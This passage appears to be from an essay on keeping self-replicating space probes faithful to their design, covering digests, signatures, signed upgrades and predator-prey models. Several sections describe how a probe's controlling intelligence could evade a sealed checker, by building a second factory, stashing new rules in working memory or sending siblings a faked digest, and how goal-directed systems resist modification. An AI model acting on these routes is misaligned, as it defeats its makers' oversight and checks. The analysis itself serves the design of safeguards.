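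Reading DNA can also introduce differences. Hernandez, Berezin and colleagues found in *Sequencing Strategy to Ensure Accurate Plasmid Assembly* that the final sequence depends partly on the sequencing method and the software that assembles the fragments. If a plasmid fails its signature check, the laboratory should therefore sequence it again, preferably by another method, just as a child probe should repeat a failed check on its own processor.

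Kar and colleagues also cut the signature from 512 letters to 164, which makes it cheaper to synthesize and less likely to disturb the plasmid. The shorter version uses an elliptic curve with a 158-bit prime, which the best general attack could break in about 2⁷⁹ steps. This signature is too weak for a probe, which has plenty of room for a longer one.

Later work put more information into the DNA. *Self-Documenting Plasmids* describes a plasmid that carries a description of itself, which users can read without knowing which plasmid they have. Kar and colleagues had outlined a version that compressed a 3,675-byte description to 1,493 bytes, or about 6,000 letters, and protected it with both a CRC and a Reed–Solomon code. The CRC confirms that a correction worked, but it wouldn't stop a forger. *Self-authenticating genomic materials in Escherichia coli via advanced genome signatures* describes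 a different system, which recorded information about a 4.5-million-letter genome in living bacteria by choosing between alternative spellings of the same genes. It found and corrected mutations on its own, but only in computer tests.

### Responding to each diagnosis

After random corruption, a probe only needs to correct the blueprint or replace it with a good copy, then check the result against the makers' digest. If a faulty processor caused the damage, the probe also has to stop using that processor and recheck everything that processor wrote. These errors are sometimes repeatable, so the probe can run a known file through the suspected processor and see whether the same damage appears.

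Repair isn't enough after tampering. *Distinguishing attacks and failures in industrial control systems*, a thesis that uses Bayesian methods to help floodgate operators, gives the example of a sensor that reports false water levels. Replacing the sensor fixes a fault, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can still get in the same way.

A probe that suspects tampering should therefore distrust everything the editor could have reached, including the checking program, the stored digest and public key, any spare copies of the blueprint, and every child built since the last check that was safe from the editor's influence. It needs a blueprint from a relative the editor couldn't have reached, and it must verify that blueprint on hardware the editor couldn't have altered. If the editor could have read the secret key for a message authentication code, no probe that shares the key can still rely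 on that code.

The makers don't have to be sure of tampering before they order a quarantine. With a u of 10⁻⁶, the probability of tampering after a suspicious result is only 0.1 per cent, but a quarantine is still worthwhile if ignoring real tampering would do more than about 1,000 times as much harm as isolating an unaltered probe. Only about one copy in a million would trigger a needless quarantine.

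## Which threats a probe civilization faces

A check is only useful if it relies on something that the source of the change can't write to. A digest can stop an editor who can change only the blueprint, but not one who can also replace the digest. The table compares five sources of change on this basis, with self-redesign split into two cases.

| Source of the change | Who chooses it | What they can write to | What answers it |
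|---|---|---|---|
| Decay and copying faults | Nobody | Anything in the probe, but only at random | Error correction, then the makers' original digest |
| An insider before launch | A member of the design team | The blueprint before the makers sign it, and perhaps the first factory | Independent inspection before launch |
| Capture by a hostile party | The captor | Everything in the captured probe | Signatures, which other probes verify |
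| Authorized upgrade | Whoever holds the makers' private keys | The blueprint of every probe that accepts the signature | A signature with a version number |
| Self-redesign with a sealed checker | The probe's controlling intelligence | The blueprint, but not the reference digest or the checking routine | The digest or signature, unless the intelligence can build without the checker |
| Self-redesign with full control | The probe's controlling intelligence | The blueprint, the reference digest and the checking routine | Nothing inside the probe, though other probes can reject its blueprint |

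### Decay and copying faults

Radiation, ageing parts and faulty copying can damage anything in a probe, including its reference digest and checking circuits. Because these faults are accidental, it is enough to correct errors in the blueprint and then check it against the makers' original digest, provided the checking circuits rarely fail.

*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an online essay, points out that a replicator also has to build the machinery that keeps its copies accurate. It compares this machinery to DNA repair enzymes, whose genes are part of the genome they repair, and to measuring instruments, whose reference standards also need calibration. The makers' original digest solves this problem for the blueprint but can't keep tools accurate. A probe doesn't have to copy its parent's ruler, though, because it can measure lengths against the wavelength of light from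 a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) claims that layers of error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations would stop probes from diverging and prevent the build-up of errors that Kowald predicted. The codes could stop divergence, but they wouldn't prevent the build-up, because Kowald's defects accumulate in the machinery, which the codes don't protect.

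A limit on generations is also hard to protect. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, examined telomeres as a model for such a limit. Human telomeres lose between 50 and 200 DNA letters each time a cell divides, and the cell stops dividing after about 50 divisions. An enzyme called telomerase can lengthen telomeres again, and cancer cells in which it is active can divide indefinitely. Ellery concludes that counters in machines would be vulnerable to similar runaway replication. A probe's counter must also change in every child, so the makers' fixed digest can't cover it.

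A chain of digests could protect the generation counter from accidents. For a limit of 40 generations, the makers choose a random string, hash it 40 times and put the final result in the blueprint. The first probe carries the original string. Each parent hashes its own string once and gives the result to its child. To find how many generations are left, the child counts how many more hashes it takes to reach the final result. Hashing a corrupted string will almost certainly never produce that result, and a child can't work backwards to its parent's string. But the chain doesn't stop deliberate cheating, because a parent can pass on its own string without hashing it.

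### An insider before launch

An insider could slip a harmful line into the design before the makers calculate its digest, which is simpler than the collision attack described earlier. If nobody notices, the digest will cover that line, so every descendant will reject any copy without it. Only inspection can catch such a change. Several teams could inspect the design separately and sign it with their own keys, and the probes could require all the signatures.

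A probe can be dangerous even if its blueprint is harmless. A compiler is a program that turns a programmer's text into machine code. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a doctored compiler that secretly added a back door whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. It also added this trick to any new version of itself that it compiled, so nobody could find the trick by reading the text of either program.

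An insider could alter the factory that builds the first probes without changing the blueprint. That factory would put a faulty checking circuit into every probe and the same alteration into every new factory. All the blueprints in the lineage would still match the makers' digest. To find the alteration, the makers could build the same blueprint in two factories designed by different teams and compare the finished machines.

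### A captured probe

A captor can read, rewrite or remove anything in a captured probe, including its checks, and can build any machine that the probe's factory can make. But the captor can't sign a blueprint, so other probes will reject an altered one as long as their own checks are intact. Version numbers guard against old blueprints.

The captor of an intelligent probe might not have to break into it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) predicts that defeated military systems will accept changes that preserve some of their original goals if the alternative is destruction. The captor would then have the help of a controlling intelligence that knows where the probe's siblings are and how they decide whom to trust. That is enough to deceive siblings that rely on a shared password, but not siblings that rely on signatures, because the private key was kept at home.

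### Authorized upgrades

The makers may want to correct a fault in the design after launch, but the corrected blueprint has a different digest, so a probe that accepts only the old digest will reject it. The makers therefore need a rule for whose changes a probe should accept. With signatures, the probe accepts changes approved by the holder of a private key. A thief who steals the key can then approve any change, and if the makers lose the key, nobody can correct anything. They can reduce both risks by keeping five keys in different places and having probes require signatures from any three, so that a thief must steal three keys and the makers can still approve changes after losing two.

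An upgrade sent from one edge of the galaxy takes about 100,000 years to reach the other. In the meantime, legitimate probes will carry different versions of the blueprint. A probe that compares another probe's digest only with its own will mistake a newer version for corruption. It should also request the signature and version number, and treat any correctly signed version as the makers' work, but install only a newer one.

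An upgrade can also do more damage than a random error. A cosmic ray alters one lineage, but a mistake in a signed blueprint can reach every probe, and the probes can't then return to the old blueprint because its version number is lower. The makers can reissue the old blueprint under a higher number, unless the mistake has disabled the receiver or the signature check. It would be safer to release each version to a few probes first, by listing those probes in the signed text.

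Probes may also need to adjust some of their own settings. Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines would print their own control circuits, which are small analogue neural networks. The printed circuits would vary slightly, so each would need its settings, or weights, tuned individually. Ellery and Eiben call this a quandary because they also want the machines' behaviour to be fixed. A probe's makers could sign a permitted range for each setting and let the probe set the exact value. The offspring limit would belong in the signed part, since the controlling intelligence could change anything outside it.

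### What a check can do about self-redesign

Suppose the controlling intelligence wants to raise the offspring limit from 48 to 176. A sealed unit in the probe holds the makers' public key and allows the factory to run only if the blueprint has a valid signature. If the intelligence can't alter this unit, it has to forge a signature or find a second preimage, and neither is feasible. But this protection assumes that only the factory can build things. A replicator carries everything it needs to make another factory, so an intelligence that controls a few robot arms might assemble one without a sealed unit.

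*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a 2008 talk, predicts that a powerful AI system will look for ways around any barrier to a change that serves its goals. It might build a separate agent to do what it can't do itself, as the probe might build a second factory. Or it might write new instructions that its existing program interprets as data, changing its behaviour but not its code.

A probe could use the second method by leaving 48 in the blueprint and adding a note to its working memory to build 176. The digest would still match, because every byte the makers signed would be unchanged. To enforce the limit, the sealed unit would have to count the finished probes itself and shut down the factory after the 48th. The makers would also need to foresee every other limit that matters and give the unit a way to measure it.

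Omohundro thinks trying to block every such route is hopeless. But his prediction is about very capable systems that have a reason to change, and a sealed unit might restrain a less capable system indefinitely.

An intelligence that controls both the reference digest and the checking routine can replace the makers' digest with its own. It could delete the check instead, but it would have good reason to keep it, because random errors are as dangerous to the new design as to the old one. A redesigned lineage that checks its copies against the new digest could be as stable as the original.

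The makers' digest is then useful only to other parties that compare digests before they trust or help the probe. If a redesigned probe offers its blueprint to a sibling, the sibling can calculate the digest itself and reject the blueprint. The digest is much less useful for deciding whether to trust the probe, because a redesigned probe can send the original digest when asked. The sibling could ask for a digest of the blueprint combined with a fresh random number, so that the probe can't prepare the answer in advance. But a probe that has kept the original blueprint can calculate the right answer from it while following the new one.

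Some computers on Earth use a protected chip to record which software has started and sign the record with a key from the chip's manufacturer. A probe's manufacturer is its parent, so a redesigned parent could give its child a chip that always reports the original software, and could certify the chip's key. Trusting the child's report therefore requires trusting all of its ancestors.

A sibling can still offer help that is safe whether or not the other probe is honest. For example, it can use its own factory to build a new probe from the signed blueprint, without sharing its fuel or spare parts. Withholding these supplies slows a redesigned probe only if that probe needs them. The makers could design probes to depend on one another for some essential part, but a probe that can redesign itself might remove that dependence.

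### Whether probes would redesign themselves

Wiley argues that we can trust probes because they would be intelligent. He thinks Sagan and Newman imagined a civilization slightly more advanced than ours that recklessly adds self-replication to an otherwise ordinary probe, while Tipler's side imagined a far more advanced civilization that builds a brilliant machine for benevolent exploration. If we can't imagine a group of wise and brilliant humans turning into a cancer that consumes the galaxy, Wiley reasons, we shouldn't expect it of such probes either.

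This argument assumes that a parent will object to an abnormal child, but a parent that made the child different on purpose won't. Elsewhere in the paper, Wiley criticises a model of colonization in which each colony either expands or stays put for ever. He adds a chance that a colony will switch, because the values of societies drift. He also suggests that an advanced civilization might become fully computerized, so that its explorers and colonists would be the same population. If so, his argument about drifting values applies to the probes too.

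Goal-directed systems may have their own reasons to resist such drift. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all of them will protect their goals from modification, because a system judges a possible change by its present goals, and a future version with different goals would usually do worse by that standard. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books, which has a reason to guard against any mutation or malicious suggestion that could give it the goal of burning them.

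The argument applies to systems that have clear goals and can predict the effect of a change. It implies that their goals will stay stable, but their blueprints may still change. Omohundro expects these systems to be strongly motivated to improve their software and hardware, because a better algorithm keeps helping them forever.

Suppose a probe's goal is to explore as many stars as possible, and its makers store the limit of 48 offspring as a separate rule. The limit gets in the way of the goal, so a probe that protects its goal perfectly has a reason to remove the limit. If the makers include the limit in the goal, the probe has a reason to defend the limit. Where the makers put the limit may therefore matter more than which hash they use to protect it.

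Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal protection. A goal may refer to its own stored value, so that changing the value achieves the goal. A system short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it doesn't expect to use. And a system in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal it to deter an attacker. He thinks the first two are unlikely to matter in practice.

Even unlikely cases matter in a large population. If one replication in a billion led to a harmful redesign, the 100 billion replications needed to explore the galaxy would produce about 100. The makers need a rate far below one in 100 billion, and an argument about what almost all systems will do can't establish that.

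Ellery and Eiben would avoid the problem by making machines that can't learn. They would train the machines' neural networks beforehand and then fix the weights. They have shown that a circuit with two such neurons can steer a small robot around obstacles. They doubt that designers could safely allow limited learning, because they think partial control gives an illusion of control and is therefore more dangerous than none.

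Their plan assumes that fixed behaviour is good enough. That is plausible on the Moon, which engineers can study beforehand, but less so for a probe that must find and process ore in a system nobody has seen. They would also prevent the machines from transmitting to one another, so probes could not compare digests by radio, though a parent could still inspect its child directly before release.

Wiley wants probes wise enough to refuse a harmful change, while Ellery and Eiben want probes that cannot make one. Either approach might work, but a probe clever enough to rewrite its blueprint and not wise enough to foresee the consequences would have neither protection.

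### What competition would favour

A few redesigned probes could matter a great deal if they spread faster than the rest. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) uses an economic model to predict which colonizers would lead an expansion. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 probes and 100 survive to found new colonies. Descendants that left earlier with fewer probes, or flew faster and lost more on the way, could still replace themselves and would pull ahead of the others. The leaders would keep getting faster until only one probe per colony survived on average, because going any faster would make them die out.

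In the model, the leaders maximise x/T, the distance between colonies divided by the time between generations, subject to

N/A ≥ 1,

where N is the number of probes that a colony launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. Raising the offspring limit from 48 to 176 would help a lineage stay in front only if the extra probes made up for the time it took to build them. Probes behind the frontier have more reason to wait and build in large numbers.

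Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, that nobody enforces claims to unoccupied stars, and that colonization lasts long enough for selection to decide who leads. He says other assumptions would also be reasonable. If a digest kept every probe's blueprint and goals the same, selection would have no differences to act on. The model therefore predicts which redesigns would win if some probes redesigned themselves, but not whether any would.

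*Space races*, a paper on the fast settlement of the universe, notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations, unlike the probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Probes could coordinate by agreeing to reject unsigned blueprints. But this wouldn't stop a redesigned lineage that was already ahead, because pursuers with the same top speed could never catch it.

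Recent work on other self-copying systems suggests that random changes are much less likely than deliberate ones to produce a lineage with a changed offspring limit. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with programs whose neural-network weights also served as their genome. The experiment followed 100 populations at each of four starting mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, most populations died out. In other cases, the mutation rate fell to zero and evolution stopped, or the programs adapted a little and then stalled. Most mutations broke the copying machinery because they affected it as well as the controller. A version that mutated only the controller did better. A probe's controlling intelligence could likewise choose to change the offspring limit without altering the copying machinery.

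Harris (2026) models this kind of directed change in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Each program designs its successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing resources that humans allocate to them. Fitness need not rise, because a program may design worse successors, which may design even worse ones. But Harris proves that if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself, fitness converges to the highest value that the programs can reach.

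A probe's fitness would be its number of successful offspring, with no human allocating resources, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who sets the fitness. A redesigned probe that protects its new blueprint with a digest can start a line of exact copies. Once a faster-spreading design appears, the same kind of check that kept the original blueprint stable would help preserve the new one.

### Models of predatory probes

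Researchers have built several models of what would happen if mutant probes began to consume other probes. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) attributes the idea to Chyba and Hand, who suggested in 2005 that such predators would greatly slow exploration of the galaxy.

Wiley replied that the predators could not catch most of their prey, because normal probes spread outwards in every direction at top speed and predators also have to stop to replicate. A mutation on one side of the home star might leave a "predator shadow", a region beyond it that no normal probe reaches, but the expansion would continue on the other sides. Enough separate mutations could surround the normal probes. Wiley thinks this is unlikely because engineers could make copying very accurate, and he adds that other civilizations' probes could fill the gaps.

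*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) simulated the two populations across a network of stars using the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use to model predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits. The populations rose and fell in cycles or settled at fixed levels, depending on the birth and death rates and on movement between stars. Large numbers of normal probes survived in both cases.

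Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that foxes starve without rabbits, while a predatory probe could still mine asteroids. If x is the number of normal probes and y the number of predators, their equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx.

Here α is the growth rate of normal probes, β is the rate at which predators destroy them, and B is the rate at which normal probes mutate into predators. Predators gain δxy from consuming normal probes, die at rate γ, and grow at rate A from raw materials.

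Because A is larger than γ, predators multiply even when they find no prey. With the paper's example values (α = 1, β = 0.5 and B = 0.01), normal probes decline once y exceeds (α − B)/β, or about 2 in the model's arbitrary units, and eventually die out. The predators take their place and spread almost as fast as normal probes would have without mutation, so predation doesn't explain why we see no probes.

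These models include mutants by assumption, with no estimate of how often they appear. Chen and colleagues say their coefficients are unknown and they care only about the general pattern. Their example value for B amounts to about one mutation per hundred births. With a 128-bit check value, undetected errors would be far rarer, and few of them would produce a predator.

Lowering B delays the first predator but doesn't change what happens afterwards. If a single past event created the predators, the normal probes die out even when B is zero. This result assumes that all the probes can reach one another, so it applies more readily within one star system than across a galaxy.

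Chen and colleagues also advise against a kill code that disables a probe when it can no longer recognise its relatives. If one mechanism controls both recognition and the search for materials, a single mutation may affect both and produce a predator that consumes only normal probes. They would keep the two functions independent, so that any predators can also live on raw materials and spread through the galaxy. This advice suits makers who want as many probes as possible, regardless of whose design they follow, but makers who care about the design would want mutants disabled.

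Unlike that kill code, a digest check happens before construction and rejects every change, not just large ones. But Chen and colleagues' concern would still apply if probes used digests to decide which machines to dismantle for parts. A loyal probe with an old blueprint might then dismantle one that had installed an authorized upgrade. Probes can avoid this by accepting any version with a valid signature as a relative, and by refusing to help probes with invalid signatures instead of attacking them.
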